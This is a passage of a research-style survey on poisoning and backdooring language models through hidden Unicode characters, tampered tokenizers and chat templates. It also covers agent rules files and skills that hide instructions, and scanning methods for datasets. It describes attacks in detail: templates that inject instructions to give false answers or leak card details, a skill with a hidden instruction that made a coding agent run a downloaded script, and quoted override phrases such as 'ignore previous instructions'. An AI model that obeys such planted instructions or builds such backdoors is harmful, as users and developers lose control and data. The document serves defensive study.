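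The software that loads tokenizers doesn't prevent such changes. According to NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity*, a common loading program accepts a vocabulary in which two words share a number. In the company's example, the instruction "deny all unauthorized users" reaches the model as an instruction to allow them. The attacker needs permission to change the file, either in the public repository or in the copy that the software keeps on the user's computer. NVIDIA recommends checking the tokenizer each time an application starts and logging the token numbers along with the text, because a log of the text alone would show the original instruction.

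Tampering can also affect a model's output. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, a post from the AI security company HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) changed the text of one vocabulary entry in Microsoft's Phi-4. The model chose the same token as before, but the tokenizer turned it into different text. In three demonstrations, web addresses in the output led through a server the tester controlled, a command for listing files became one that deleted a file, and every request to run a program came with another that the user had not made. Divyanshu reports no success rates, but the substitution is mechanical, so it should happen whenever the model produces that token.

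The same change worked in three common model file formats. It also persists through fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights but normally leaves the vocabulary alone, so models that others build from the download inherit the altered file. NVIDIA notes that one tokenizer may serve hundreds of derived models.

*When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places* (2026) shows that a planted token can surface after developers transplant one model's tokenizer into another. In one example, the resulting model inserted an insult into its arithmetic while working through a school maths problem. Its perplexity on a standard text collection rose by at most 0.5, so a routine quality check would have found little wrong.

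None of these tests added a hidden character to a tokenizer or used one as a signal. For hidden characters, a tokenizer's settings may matter more than its vocabulary. For example, switching off the cleaning step in BERT's tokenizer could expose a model to characters its developer assumed it would never receive. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

### Chat templates that add instructions

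A chat template runs every time a user sends a message, and it can contain conditions, so it can add text to only some conversations. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, altered the templates of 18 open models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. When the user's message contained a certain ordinary phrase, such as a polite request for precision, the altered template put an extra instruction ahead of everything else the model received. Without the phrase, the model received the same text as with the original template.

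They first used this to make models give wrong answers. They asked each model 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, using the original or altered template with or without the phrase. Neither the phrase nor the altered template made much difference alone, changing accuracy by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Together they lowered average accuracy from about 90% to 15%.

| Model | Correct answers, original template without the phrase | Correct answers, altered template with the phrase |
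|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Average of all 18 models | 89.6% | 14.8% |

The models were following the extra instruction, which asked for plausible but wrong answers. One model reported that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest. In the Llama family, accuracy on triggered questions fell steadily as the models got larger. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions more faithfully are easier to exploit in this way, though they note that they have not shown this to be the cause.

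In a second test, the extra instruction asked for a link chosen by the attacker. The models included the link in 90% of triggered answers when it was visible, 81% when it was "hidden", and 67% when it was encoded. The "hidden" link was in an HTML comment, which browsers don't display, and didn't involve hidden Unicode characters.

The same method worked on agents. On one standard set of agent tasks, three models carried out the attacker's instruction in 60.9%, 68.9% and 19.2% of triggered attempts, and in no more than 0.8% of untriggered attempts. A defence that marks off the documents an agent reads made no measurable difference, because the instruction came from the template. Fogel and colleagues also gave a shopping agent invented card details, which it sent to their server in all four triggered trials and in none of the three untriggered ones.

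In *BadTemplate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a simpler design, in which the altered template always includes an instruction to give a certain label to any text containing a chosen word or sentence. The model must therefore detect the trigger itself, whereas in the other study the template detects it. This may be why their results vary so much. With a word as the trigger, Llama-3.1-70B gave the attacker's label to 99.6% of film-review sentences but only 35.6% of Amazon product reviews. Mistral-Small gave it to 16.6% of the Amazon reviews, no more than an accurate, untampered model would, because a sixth of those reviews belonged to the attacker's category anyway.

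Wang and colleagues also report success rates between 91% and 100% for three models that they class as closed, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They could not alter those models' templates, so they put the same instruction in the system prompt, where a developer tells a model how to behave. The results show that the models obey such an instruction when they receive it, but not that an outsider could tamper with a closed model's template.

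Both studies used visible triggers and instructions. A tokenizer that deletes hidden characters would not protect against a template that reacted to them, because the template processes the text first.

### What the platforms checked

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, whose scanners check for known malware, unsafe loading code and other technical faults. The scan of an altered Phi-4 model finished without a warning, and the researchers then removed all the models. Wang and colleagues found that the platform's checks also missed their altered templates. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the defences on model-sharing sites are meant to catch code that runs while a model loads and don't examine how the model behaves later, so they can miss altered weights as well as templates.

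These tests show that a template can pass the scanners even when it contains an instruction in plain English that anyone who opens the file can read. None of the uploaded templates contained hidden characters, so the tests don't show whether the scanners would flag such characters.

Tokenizer files appear to have received no more attention than chat templates. *Tampered Tokenizers*, a post by the security company ControlPlane, cites HiddenLayer as saying that no public scanner checked for altered tokenizers at the time. HiddenLayer sells security products for AI systems and so has an interest in publicizing such gaps, but the results for chat templates make the claim believable. Altered tokenizers could reach many users, since Hugging Face's tokenizer software had 167 million downloads in April 2026, according to ControlPlane.

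Asking another model to review the templates didn't help much. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o five times whether each of 40 altered templates contained harmful instructions. They report that it flagged the template in 15 of the 200 answers and never flagged an unaltered one. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might do better.

Fogel and colleagues reported the problem in June 2025 to Hugging Face and to the developers of LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer. Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system, and LM Studio's developers replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. Such a review might take less work than it sounds, because the more than 1.8 million files that Hugging Face hosted in April 2026 in GGUF, the format of the files the researchers altered, contained only 3,130 different chat templates.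 A reviewer can also compare a template with the original developer's version, although many organisations change their templates for legitimate reasons.

### Hidden text in instruction files

Many agents read plain text files that tell them how to work, and people share these files online. Researchers have used hidden characters directly in such files. Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, reported that hidden Unicode characters could conceal instructions in the "rules files" that programmers use to instruct these two coding assistants. An assistant that followed the hidden instructions would add malicious code to the programmer's project, and someone reading the rules file would see nothing unusual. Karliner works for Pillar Security, as do two of the researchers behind the larger chat-template study.

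In February 2026 Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who had earlier explained why ChatGPT could read tag characters, hid an instruction in a skill, a folder of instructions for a particular kind of task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and other companies' agents now use it too. *Scary Agent Skills*, a post on Rehberger's site Embrace The Red, describes how he copied OpenAI's published skill on secure programming and added the instruction in tag characters, which left the file looking unchanged. When he used the skill in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent followed the hidden instruction, printing a phrase and running a command that downloaded a script from his website.

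He had set the agent to run commands without asking for permission. Normally it would have asked first, though an inattentive user might have approved. He also got the attack to work in GitHub Copilot with a Claude 4.5 model. When he tried again on February 10, Claude Code repeatedly detected the invisible characters and refused. He could not tell whether Anthropic had added this protection on purpose, and he found no such protection for skills on Anthropic's website, claude.ai.

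This result seems to conflict with Graves's finding that models almost never followed hidden instructions without a hint. But Rehberger describes demonstrations, not a series of trials, so his post doesn't show how often the attack fails. The setting also differs, because Graves put the hidden text beside a trivia question, whereas an agent reads a skill for its instructions. Graves's low rates may therefore underestimate the risk from files that agents treat as trusted guidance.

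Rehberger also scanned two public collections of skills, one of them OpenAI's. He found hidden characters in both, mostly in emoji and in a few files for testing scanners, but he found nothing that looked like a concealed instruction.

### Lookalike repositories

An attacker who alters a model file still needs someone to download it. One way to achieve this is typosquatting, which means publishing something harmful under a name that resembles a trusted one. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how people name shared models, identified no case of typosquatting on Hugging Face. Its researchers expected it to happen and thought that the usual checks would miss some cases. Those checks look for small differences between package names, but legitimate model names often differ only slightly, for example in version or size.

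HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word. Its instructions were to run a program that, on Windows, installed password-stealing software. In under 18 hours it became the platform's top trending repository, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these figures almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in two patterns that looked automatically generated. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

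The imitation used no hidden characters or homoglyphs, and the attack depended on users running a program themselves. An altered tokenizer or chat template in the same repository would have required less action from users, because the software that runs a model normally loads both files automatically.

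## Hidden characters found in public text, code and attacks

People have found hidden characters in web pages, program code, emails and chatbot output. Many got there by accident. Criminals have inserted others, mostly to get malware past programmers or phishing emails past filters. There seems to be no good count of zero-width or tag characters across a whole web corpus, so estimates of how common they are have to rely on narrower searches.

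### Counts in web pages and project descriptions

The "Open-Internet Measurement" section of Boucher's thesis measures how search engines behave, not how many pages contain hidden characters. Boucher made between one and nine imperceptible changes to each of 100 questions and sent them to Google and Bing. The altered questions returned 26,404 addresses, from 6,567 websites, that the originals did not. He did not check whether any of the pages were malicious. The five addresses that came up most often had fragmented text or, in one case, a broken PDF on a NASA website. The altered questions had apparently matched pages that were already garbled by accident.

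Search engines are also poor tools for finding hidden characters. Boucher separately measured how well different characters hid a page from an ordinary query. Zero-width spaces scored 100% on Google and 98% on Bing. The two joiners scored 1% and 2% on Google, which evidently ignored them, but 98% on Bing.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched the pages at 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 release, for text that gives instructions to AI systems. A program looked for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", and reviewers checked the 27,860 matches by hand or in groups of similar cases. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

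Ordinary web techniques hid most of these instructions from human readers. Some were in the headers that a server sends ahead of a page or in comments in the page source, and others were in text too small or faint to read. The researchers' list of hiding techniques does not include hidden characters, but their method would probably have missed them, because an instruction spelled out in tag characters, or one with a zero-width space inside the word "ignore", does not match a search for a plain phrase.

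Site operators were responsible for about 81% of the confirmed instructions, and more than half of theirs were in headers. Corpus builders normally discard headers when they extract a page's text, so instructions there would rarely reach a model in training.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a search of the READMEs, or front-page descriptions, of the two million most-starred projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers found 360,225 stretches of hidden text and reviewed by hand 1,797 that involved invisible Unicode characters. After all their checks, 107 projects contained hidden text that they counted as a genuine finding. They classed 23 of these as defensive and only four as attacks. The four attacks may have used other ways of hiding text, so the search found at most four projects with an attack written in hidden characters.

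Popular projects have more people watching them than most, so the rate could be higher in the obscure ones that also end up in training data. But automatic counts can easily exaggerate. The researchers' first labels marked 1,019 items across the study's datasets as attacks. After manual review, 32 were still labelled as attacks and 830 were not findings of any kind.

Many of the odd characters in public text and code are there by accident. Some come from the misread encodings in program code. Zhang and colleagues also found private-use characters, left over from an old Symbol font, in a sample of mathematical web text. These made up 25% of the characters that the tokenizer had to split into bytes. They may show as blanks or boxes today, but they were originally ordinary mathematical symbols.

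### Trojan Source and a scan of public code

In June 2021 Boucher and his colleagues found that direction controls could make source code appear to do something different from what it does, a technique they called Trojan Source. An attacker puts the controls inside a comment or quoted text, where most programming languages allow any character. A code editor applies the controls and shows the characters in a different order, but the compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, reads the characters in their stored order.

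For example, a reviewer might see a line that lets only administrators continue. In the stored file, the same line is part of a comment, so the compiler skips it and everyone can continue. The researchers made this deception work in 12 languages, including C, Java, JavaScript, Python and SQL. They warned 19 organisations before publishing in November 2021, and many makers of compilers, editors and code-sharing sites released fixes. The main defence is to reject or flag any direction control opened inside a comment or quoted text and not closed there.

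A language model trained on such a file receives the characters in their stored order, as the compiler does, so someone reviewing a code dataset on screen could approve a harmless-looking program while the model learns from a different one. Boucher lists invisible poisoning of training sets as a possible use of manipulated text encodings, but did not train a model on Trojan Source files.

Boucher asked GitHub to search its public code to see whether anyone had already used the technique. The search found unclosed direction controls in 7,444 of more than a billion commits (saved sets of changes) made from January to mid-October 2021, or fewer than eight per million. In all, 2,096 files from those commits were still public.

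Boucher judged 98.8% of the results to be false positives. Some were control characters at the start of file paths, and others were badly formed text in right-to-left languages. He suspects that programming tools inserted most of them automatically. The other 1.2%, about 25 files if the percentage refers to files, used methods similar to Trojan Source. They included a security tool's example of the problem it detects, and deliberately obscured JavaScript, which Boucher notes isn't necessarily malicious. Two came from organisations that had received his confidential warning and were trying the technique in public. None of his examples is a clear attack on a real project. Volunteers for the Rust programming language also searched everything ever submitted to its package library and found no sign of the technique.

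The GitHub search is only narrowly reassuring, because it covered one misuse of one kind of hidden character and was done before the method was public. It did not cover zero-width characters, tag characters or homoglyphs. It also left out markup files such as web pages, which are closer to the prose in a typical corpus.

### Unusual spaces in chatbot output

Chatbots can add unusual characters to public text. According to Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks*, the company Rumi Technologies noticed that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models put narrow no-break spaces (U+202F) in their answers, particularly long ones such as essays. Users later reported the same from GPT-5. On OpenAI's community forum, one user described having to tell the model not to use this character.

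The narrow no-break space shows on screen as a slightly thin space, so it is not strictly a hidden character. Some languages and style guides use it to keep a number and its unit, or a word and its punctuation mark, on the same line. NFKC normalisation turns it into an ordinary space.

Rumi suspected that the spaces were a watermark, a deliberate mark identifying text as machine-written. OpenAI told Rumi that they were not intentional but a "quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning", the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. Aragon Research points out that the spaces followed a pattern and so were unlikely to be random. But a typographic habit learned in training would also follow a pattern, so this does not settle whether they were a watermark. OpenAI's explanation also leaves open how the habit began. Users on the forum guessed, without evidence, that the training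 data contained the character by mistake.

If OpenAI is right, its models learned to use an unusual space character systematically without anyone intending it. The behavior adds noise to the web but is not a backdoor. People publish chatbot answers, crawlers collect them, and a later model may train on the spaces. A developer who finds many of these spaces in a new dataset should therefore suspect machine-written text before an attacker.

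### Glassworm: malware in variation selectors

Glassworm is a malware campaign that hides harmful code in files that programmers share. Aikido Security, which sells code-scanning tools, first noticed the method in March 2025 in packages on npm, the main library of shared JavaScript code. In October 2025 it found the same method in extensions for code editors, and then in GitHub repositories. In *Glassworm Is Back*, Makari (2026) reported for Aikido that a new wave had put the attackers' code in at least 151 GitHub repositories, apparently between March 3 and March 9, 2026.

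The malicious code has two parts. One is quoted text that looks empty but contains a long run of hidden characters that encode a program. The other is a short piece of visible code that decodes the characters and runs the program. In earlier incidents, the hidden program downloaded another one that could steal passwords and access keys. The attackers surrounded the additions with believable small edits, such as bug fixes and changes to documentation. Makari suspects they used AI to write these edits, because tailoring so many by hand would take too long.

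Makari's count came from searching GitHub for the visible decoder. He considers it too low, because many of the affected repositories had already disappeared. The search would also have missed repositories where attackers had changed the decoder.

Makari and Tom's Hardware's *Invisible malicious code attacks 151 GitHub repos and VS Code* both describe the hidden characters as "private use", but the ranges they give, U+FE00 to U+FE0F and U+E0100 to U+E01EF, are variation selectors. OpenSourceMalware's *GlassWorm Invades GitHub, NPM, VS Code, and Python* names them correctly. MITRE ATT&CK's April 2026 entry on invisible Unicode describes the two kinds of character separately but lists Glassworm as an example of private-use characters.

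A defender who relied on these mistaken descriptions and removed only private-use characters would leave Glassworm's hidden code untouched, as would one who removed only characters in Unicode's Format category. Li and colleagues left variation selectors out of their pipeline tests, so it is unclear how often these characters survive cleaning.

Some reports put the campaign at more than 433 compromised repositories, packages and extensions. OpenSourceMalware reached this total by combining its own findings with those of three security companies, after finding that the attacks shared servers and an account on the Solana blockchain. The attackers used the blockchain, a public record of transactions, to pass on instructions. Not all of these attacks used hidden characters.

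| Where the malicious code was | Number | Hidden characters |
|---|---|---|
| Python repositories on GitHub | More than 200 | No; the attackers disguised the code in other ways |
| JavaScript and TypeScript repositories on GitHub | At least 151 | Yes |
| Extensions on Open VSX | 72 | Yes, in the one that OpenSourceMalware examined |
| npm packages | More than 10 | Yes, in the two that Makari names |

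The figure for extensions is the hardest to interpret. The Hacker News (2026) reports in *GlassWorm Supply-Chain Attack Abuses 72 Open VSX Extensions to Target Developers* that some extensions were harmless at first and later began installing a second, malicious one, so they would not have needed hidden characters of their own. The campaign was still active in the autumn. In *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders*, Boychenko (2026) described two malicious colour themes for a code editor, part of a linked group of extensions with thousands of installations.

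Glassworm files could easily end up in training data, because code corpora draw heavily on GitHub. Anyone who copied an affected repository in that week of March would have kept the malicious version even if the owner later repaired or deleted the repository, much as a Wikipedia snapshot keeps vandalism that editors have since reverted. But the attackers wanted programmers to run the code. As training data, each file is a decoder followed by a long run of rare tokens, with nothing to link them to a behaviour that the attackers might want from a model. The files are evidence that hidden characters get past people who review code, which an attacker on training data would also need. The same applies to the instruction files for AI agents in which Rehberger and Karliner demonstrated hidden text.

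### Tag characters in phishing emails

Spammers used hidden characters well before language models became popular. *Fall of Giants* mentions a phishing method that the security company Avanan discovered in late 2018. The senders put zero-width characters inside malicious links, and Microsoft's filters for Office 365 failed to recognise the links.

In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a much larger campaign that used tag characters. Its researchers had written a rule to detect emails with hidden instructions to AI assistants by looking for any character in the tag block. At first the rule kept matching harmless messages that contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales. After they excluded these emoji, most of the remaining matches came from security software and from people testing or forwarding examples.

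The rule matched about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. Weekday volumes stayed between 1 million and 2.37 million during the first phase, peaking on February 26, and fell by roughly 80% by late March. The campaign almost stopped at weekends, and its use of tag characters dropped sharply after May 15. About 96% of the matching messages came from addresses with finance-themed names, offering business loans and credit.

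Microsoft's researchers examined a sample of the messages and found no instructions to an AI system, although researchers associate tag characters with concealed messages. The senders had put a single tag character, the invisible counterpart of a space, inside words such as "funding". A reader saw the normal word, but a filter searching for "funding" would not find it, and a filter based on a language model might receive "fun", an unfamiliar token and "ding". Microsoft recommends removing hidden characters before a filter looks for keywords.

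Parts of Microsoft's system that did not depend on the tag characters, such as checks on the sender's reputation and the links, flagged more than 99% of the messages. This suggests that the trick did little to help the senders, but Microsoft sells the filter, and its post doesn't compare these messages with similar ones that lacked tag characters. If those parts of the system missed just under 1% of the messages on February 9, that would still be about 13,000 emails. ActiveCampaign, the marketing platform that relayed most of the messages, told Microsoft that its own checks gave the same result with and without the characters.

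The campaign targeted filters that were already in use, and private emails rarely enter public corpora. However, companies do train spam filters on the mail they receive. A filter trained on emails from these months could learn that tag characters indicate spam, because so many spam messages contained them and so few others did. A backdoor relies on the same kind of learning, but here the character pushes the model towards the right answer. A filter trained on too few examples of the three flags, though, might mistake them for a sign of fraud.

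### Whether anyone has poisoned a deployed model this way

None of these measurements and incident reports describes a deployed model poisoned with hidden characters. MITRE ATT&CK lists only one example, Glassworm, in its entry on invisible Unicode. Attackers may have little reason to try poisoning, because stolen passwords are worth money immediately, while an attacker who poisons training data has to wait for a developer to collect the text, train on it and release the model, and may never learn whether the attack worked.

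The absence of reports is still only weak evidence that such poisoning has not happened. Outsiders can't search the data because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the companies behind widely used models do not publish their pretraining corpora. A backdoored model also looks normal in routine use, and a user who triggered the backdoor by accident would probably mistake the strange answer for an ordinary error. In the Glassworm case, investigators had a visible decoder to search for and malware that contacted known servers, but a poisoned dataset might provide neither clue.

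The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that none have happened if most such attacks go undiscovered or unpublished. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers discovered and published each attack independently with a probability of 5%. If ten attacks had taken place, the chance that nobody had reported any of them would be 0.95^10, or about 60%. If the probability were 50%, that chance would be about 0.1%, and the lack of reports would be strong evidence that fewer attacks had taken place. Nobody has measured the actual probability of discovery and publication. A developer that found hidden characters in its own training data might also not disclose them, particularly if it could not tell whether they had done any harm.

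## Finding hidden characters in datasets and model files

Anyone who has the files, as the developers of widely used models do, can easily find hidden characters with a program that reads code points, because the characters are hidden only on screen. Most are harmless, so a useful method also has to narrow the search to the ones that matter, which is harder.

### Listing characters by category

The simplest scan reads the text one code point at a time, looks each one up in Unicode's published tables, and records the position of every character on a chosen list. It needs only one pass through the data, and corpus builders already make several for other reasons, so it adds very little computing time.

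How many hidden characters a search finds depends on the list it uses. *Fall of Giants* used 24 hand-picked zero-width characters, while Li and colleagues later found 130 characters that showed nothing on screen. Searching by Unicode category covers more, but no single category is enough, since the Format category omits variation selectors. The default-ignorable property includes them but leaves out the old teletype codes, private-use characters and the blank braille pattern, which Unicode treats as an ordinary symbol.

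The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) provides a good starting list of characters to look for. The characters it keeps out of identifiers, such as usernames, web domains and variable names, include all default-ignorable characters, private-use and unassigned code points, and control characters other than white space. A scanner for program code should also look for unusual line breaks. *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024) gives the example of a safety check that appears on its own line in an editor, separated from the comment above by the line separator U+2028. The compiler doesn't recognise U+2028 as a line break, so it treats the check as part of the comment and skips it.

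A scan that uses a list of this kind will not find homoglyphs. It also reports every joiner in correctly spelled Persian and every emoji that contains a variation selector, so its matches need further checking.

### Checking whether a character belongs where it is

A joiner has no purpose inside the English word "password", but the same character may be part of the spelling of a Persian word. The Unicode Consortium publishes three rules for telling such cases apart. Two of them refer to the virama, a sign in Indic scripts that removes a consonant's built-in vowel.

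| Character | Where the rule allows it | A word that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width non-joiner | Between two letters that would otherwise connect in a joined-up script | A Persian word that means "a letter" with the character and "names of" without it |
| Zero-width non-joiner | After a consonant and virama, before another letter | The Malayalam word for "eyewitness", which is misspelled without it |
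| Zero-width joiner | After a consonant and virama, unless a vowel sign follows | The Sinhala spelling of "Sri" in "Sri Lanka" |

A scanner would flag any joiner that fits none of these patterns. Joiners are rare in most text, so the scanner seldom has to apply the rules, and the Unicode Consortium expects no significant slowdown.

The rules are for identifiers, so a corpus scanner needs additional ones. It should accept joiners in the emoji sequences that Unicode lists, tag characters in the three flags that use them, and variation selectors in the permitted combinations. Omitting the rule for variation selectors would leave a serious gap, because Glassworm's hidden code consisted of them. According to a 2022 working document from the Unicode Consortium, the standard definition of an identifier allows all 256 variation selectors, and most of them have no visible effect in almost any context.

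Even the full set of rules is too loose for some languages and too strict for others. Tamil needs a joiner in only one case, but the rules allow it in many others where it changes nothing on screen. They also reject a joiner before a virama, even though it changes how some scripts look. No published study appears to give the rules' false-positive rate on a web corpus.

Counting the hidden characters in a row is another useful test. Graves recommends that filters target the patterns that concealed messages produce instead of removing whole classes of characters. Ordinary text seldom has more than two hidden characters together, apart from the flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which each end in six tag characters. A hidden sentence needs at least one hidden character per letter, and the marks that Li and colleagues used came in groups of four, so this test would catch both. It would miss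 a single zero-width space, so it has to be used with the other tests.

### Comparing text before and after normalisation

A scanner can also normalise a document and check what changes. NFKC_Casefold is the only standard form that deletes most hidden characters, but it also converts capitals to lower case, so it changes almost every document. The scanner therefore has to compare two versions, one with NFKC and lower case only and one with NFKC_Casefold. If "Password" contains a zero-width space, the first version has nine characters and the second has eight.

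Checking a single document with NFKC_Casefold finds the same characters as searching for the default-ignorable property, and has the same blind spots. It is more useful for comparing documents with each other. Two reviews that differ before NFKC_Casefold and match afterwards may look identical to a reader but produce different tokens. This comparison would have matched each poisoned copy in the *BadNL* experiments with its original, which often had a different label. It would find nothing if an attacker contributed only new text. It adds little work for dataset builders who already normalise text to find duplicates.

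Comparing a document with its NFKC-normalized version reveals some homoglyphs, such as the mathematical letters in the poisoned translation data. It also flags superscripts, ligatures and non-breaking spaces, and it misses Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones because NFKC doesn't change them.

### Reducing look-alikes to a common form

The Unicode Consortium defines a procedure for detecting look-alike letters that turns any string into a "skeleton". The procedure separates letters from their accents, removes default-ignorable characters, replaces each remaining character with the standard representative of its look-alike group, and separates accents again. Two strings count as confusable if their skeletons match. For example, "Paypal" has the same skeleton whether it is written with a Cyrillic "а" or a Latin one. A fuller version first puts the characters in the order they appear on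 screen, which also deals with direction controls.

The procedure also changes ordinary text, turning the digit 1 into a lower-case "l", for example, so a document almost never matches its own skeleton. The practical method is to check whether the skeleton of each unfamiliar word in a corpus matches that of a common word. This should work well against the attack in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, which took its look-alikes from the Unicode Consortium's own list, but it would miss any look-alike not on the list. The blogger paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, puts the list at about 6,565 characters. For the 31 in the title, NFKC and the list give different replacements, so normalising first can change the result. The Unicode Consortium also warns against storing skeletons for later use, because they can change between versions of Unicode.

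The main weakness is false alarms in other alphabets. The Russian word "сор" ("litter") has the same skeleton as the English "cop", and the Unicode Consortium expects a check for whole words like this to flag many legitimate ones. Highlighting individual letters is worse. The Consortium calls the false-positive rates "unacceptable" for non-Latin scripts and expects people who write in them to turn the warnings off.

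Boucher suggests looking for words that mix alphabets, because people who write in two languages often switch alphabets between words but rarely within one. This check takes little computation and avoids flagging ordinary Russian text, but it misses a word written entirely in the wrong alphabet, such as "scope" in Cyrillic letters. It also produces false alarms in program code, where a Russian programmer may write "HTTPЗапрос" for "HTTPRequest". The Unicode Consortium addresses this by splitting such names into parts and checking each one. Some mixed words are typing mistakes, made when someone switches keyboard layouts mid-word and doesn't notice that the first letter came from the wrong alphabet.

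### Rendering the text and reading it back

Boucher's most general defence is to render the text as an image and run text-recognition software on the image. The software works only from the visible text, so its output omits invisible characters and gives reordered text in the order displayed.

Boucher tested this defence on attacks against an English-French translation model from Facebook, with 500 altered sentences for each of the four kinds of change. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. It also lowered the model's BLEU score on unaltered text by 6.2%, because the recognition software sometimes misread the text.

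The experiment protected a finished model's input. A program checking training data this way would compare the stored text with the text read from the image, and any recognition error would look like a hidden change. If, for example, the software misread one character in 10,000 and a typical document had 5,000 characters, about 39% of clean documents would contain at least one error, or 3.9 million out of 10 million. Rendering a whole corpus would also take far more computing time than looking up code points. The method is better suited to a second check on documents that another scan has flagged, particularly those with suspected homoglyphs.

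The recognition software must be trustworthy. In *Invisible Threats*, a tampered program added joiners to text it read from marked images. A developer who uses this defence should therefore also scan the output for hidden characters.

### Counting by source

A backdoor has to appear in many training examples before a model learns it, so counting hidden characters across the whole dataset can reveal patterns that the methods described so far miss, because they check one document or word at a time. Each time the scanner finds hidden characters, it records the exact sequence, the website or contributor it came from and, in labelled data, the label.

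A high count is a reason to look more closely, but it may have an innocent cause. If 2% of all documents contain hidden characters and one website has them in 390 of its 400 pages, its publishing software probably inserts them. It would be more suspicious if 30 of those pages contained the same four-character sequence inside ordinary sentences. A strong association between a hidden character and a label is a stronger signal. In the earlier made-up example, 100 film reviews contained a zero-width space and all 100 had the label "positive". If the character were unrelated to the label and half of all reviews were positive, that would practically never happen by chance. A reviewer still has to check whether the labels are right, because tag characters used by spammers would also be strongly associated with a correct "spam" label.

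Counting by website fails if the attacker spreads the poison thinly, as in the estimate by Graf and colleagues, which assumes one comment per page. Counting identical sequences across all sources would still work. Homoglyphs need a different count, because the tokenizer can turn many different look-alikes into the same [UNK] token. The developer can count these unknown tokens after tokenizing the data and check whether they cluster under one label.

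No published study appears to have tested these counts on a poisoned corpus. The closest evidence is from Microsoft's email filters, where the number of messages with tag characters rose about sixtyfold in a day. The jump made the spam campaign obvious, but the spammers were not trying to keep the total low.

### How many flags would be right

Even an accurate scan can produce mostly false alarms if poisoned documents are rare enough. For example, a corpus of 10 million documents might contain 250 poisoned ones, the number that worked in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The other numbers in this example are invented. If 2% of the documents carry harmless hidden characters, a scan that flags every document with a hidden character would wrongly flag 200,000. A scan that applies context rules might wrongly flag only 1,000, but those would still outnumber the poisoned documents four to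 one.

| | Flag every hidden character | Apply context rules |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless documents flagged | 200,000 | 1,000 |
| Poisoned documents flagged | 250 | 250 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 0.1% | 20% |
| Time to review all flags at two minutes each | 6,675 hours | 42 hours |

The first scan misses nothing, but one person would need more than three years of full-time work to review its output. Reviewing the second scan's output would take about a week, and the reviewer would soon notice that one in five flagged documents contained the same sequence.

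The 20% figure assumes that the context rules catch all 250 poisoned documents. If they missed 100, the poisoned share of flagged documents would fall to 13%, and the developer would have no way of knowing that any were missing. The same scan would produce 1,000 flags even if the corpus contained no poison, so the number of flags doesn't measure the danger.

Boucher's search of GitHub for unclosed direction controls also returned thousands of results, almost all of them false positives. Boucher points out that the rule could still work well in a compiler or code viewer. It matched such a small share of commits that an individual programmer would hardly ever see a false alarm.

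### Deleting or quarantining

A developer who finds hidden characters can delete them and keep the rest of the text, or set the affected documents aside unchanged until someone examines them.

Deleting hidden characters takes few resources and no reviewers. If it is done before training, it leaves the model no trigger to learn. Boucher considers deletion adequate for many applications that process ordinary text, and Boucher and colleagues called for this kind of input cleaning when they first published their attacks. But on their accompanying website, *Most Text-Based ML Systems Are Broken*, they caution that a defence suited to English may be wrong for a multilingual system. For example, a model trained on Persian text without its non-joiners would learn wrong spellings.

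Deleting the hidden characters also leaves the rest of the poison in the data. Without the zero-width spaces, nobody can pick out the 100 mislabelled film reviews to correct their labels or find out who contributed them. In a poisoned pretraining document, the random text after the trigger would remain.

Quarantine preserves this evidence, but the developer must then review the documents or lose them from the corpus. In the example, setting aside every document with a hidden character would remove 2% of the corpus, mostly text in languages that need these characters. If the aim is only to protect the model, it is sensible to apply the context rules and discard all 1,250 flagged documents unread, which would remove about 0.01% of the corpus. However, automatic discarding lets outsiders remove text from a dataset, for example by posting comments with hidden characters on a rival's pages. Boucher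 raises the same concern about filters that discard words with mixed alphabets, and thinks that in many applications it is safer to stop and raise an alarm.

A pipeline can combine deletion with quarantine. It can first record each hidden sequence with its position and source, which takes little storage. It can then delete isolated characters that have no function in the surrounding script, keep characters that pass the context rules, and quarantine documents that contain long runs of hidden characters, stray tag characters or a sequence that recurs across unrelated sources.

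Reviewers need software that shows them the flagged characters. The Unicode Consortium recommends that editors let users make default-ignorable characters visible without cancelling their effect. One of its examples is an Arabic sentence stating that YouTube is a subsidiary of Google. If the visible markers stop the direction controls from working, the sentence reads as if Google were the subsidiary. The Consortium suggests a thin bar for the non-joiner, a bar topped with an "x" for the joiner, and an outline around a character with a variation selector. It notes that Notepad already marks joiners this way and that Visual Studio Code outlines variation selectors.

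### Why a tokenizer needs different rules

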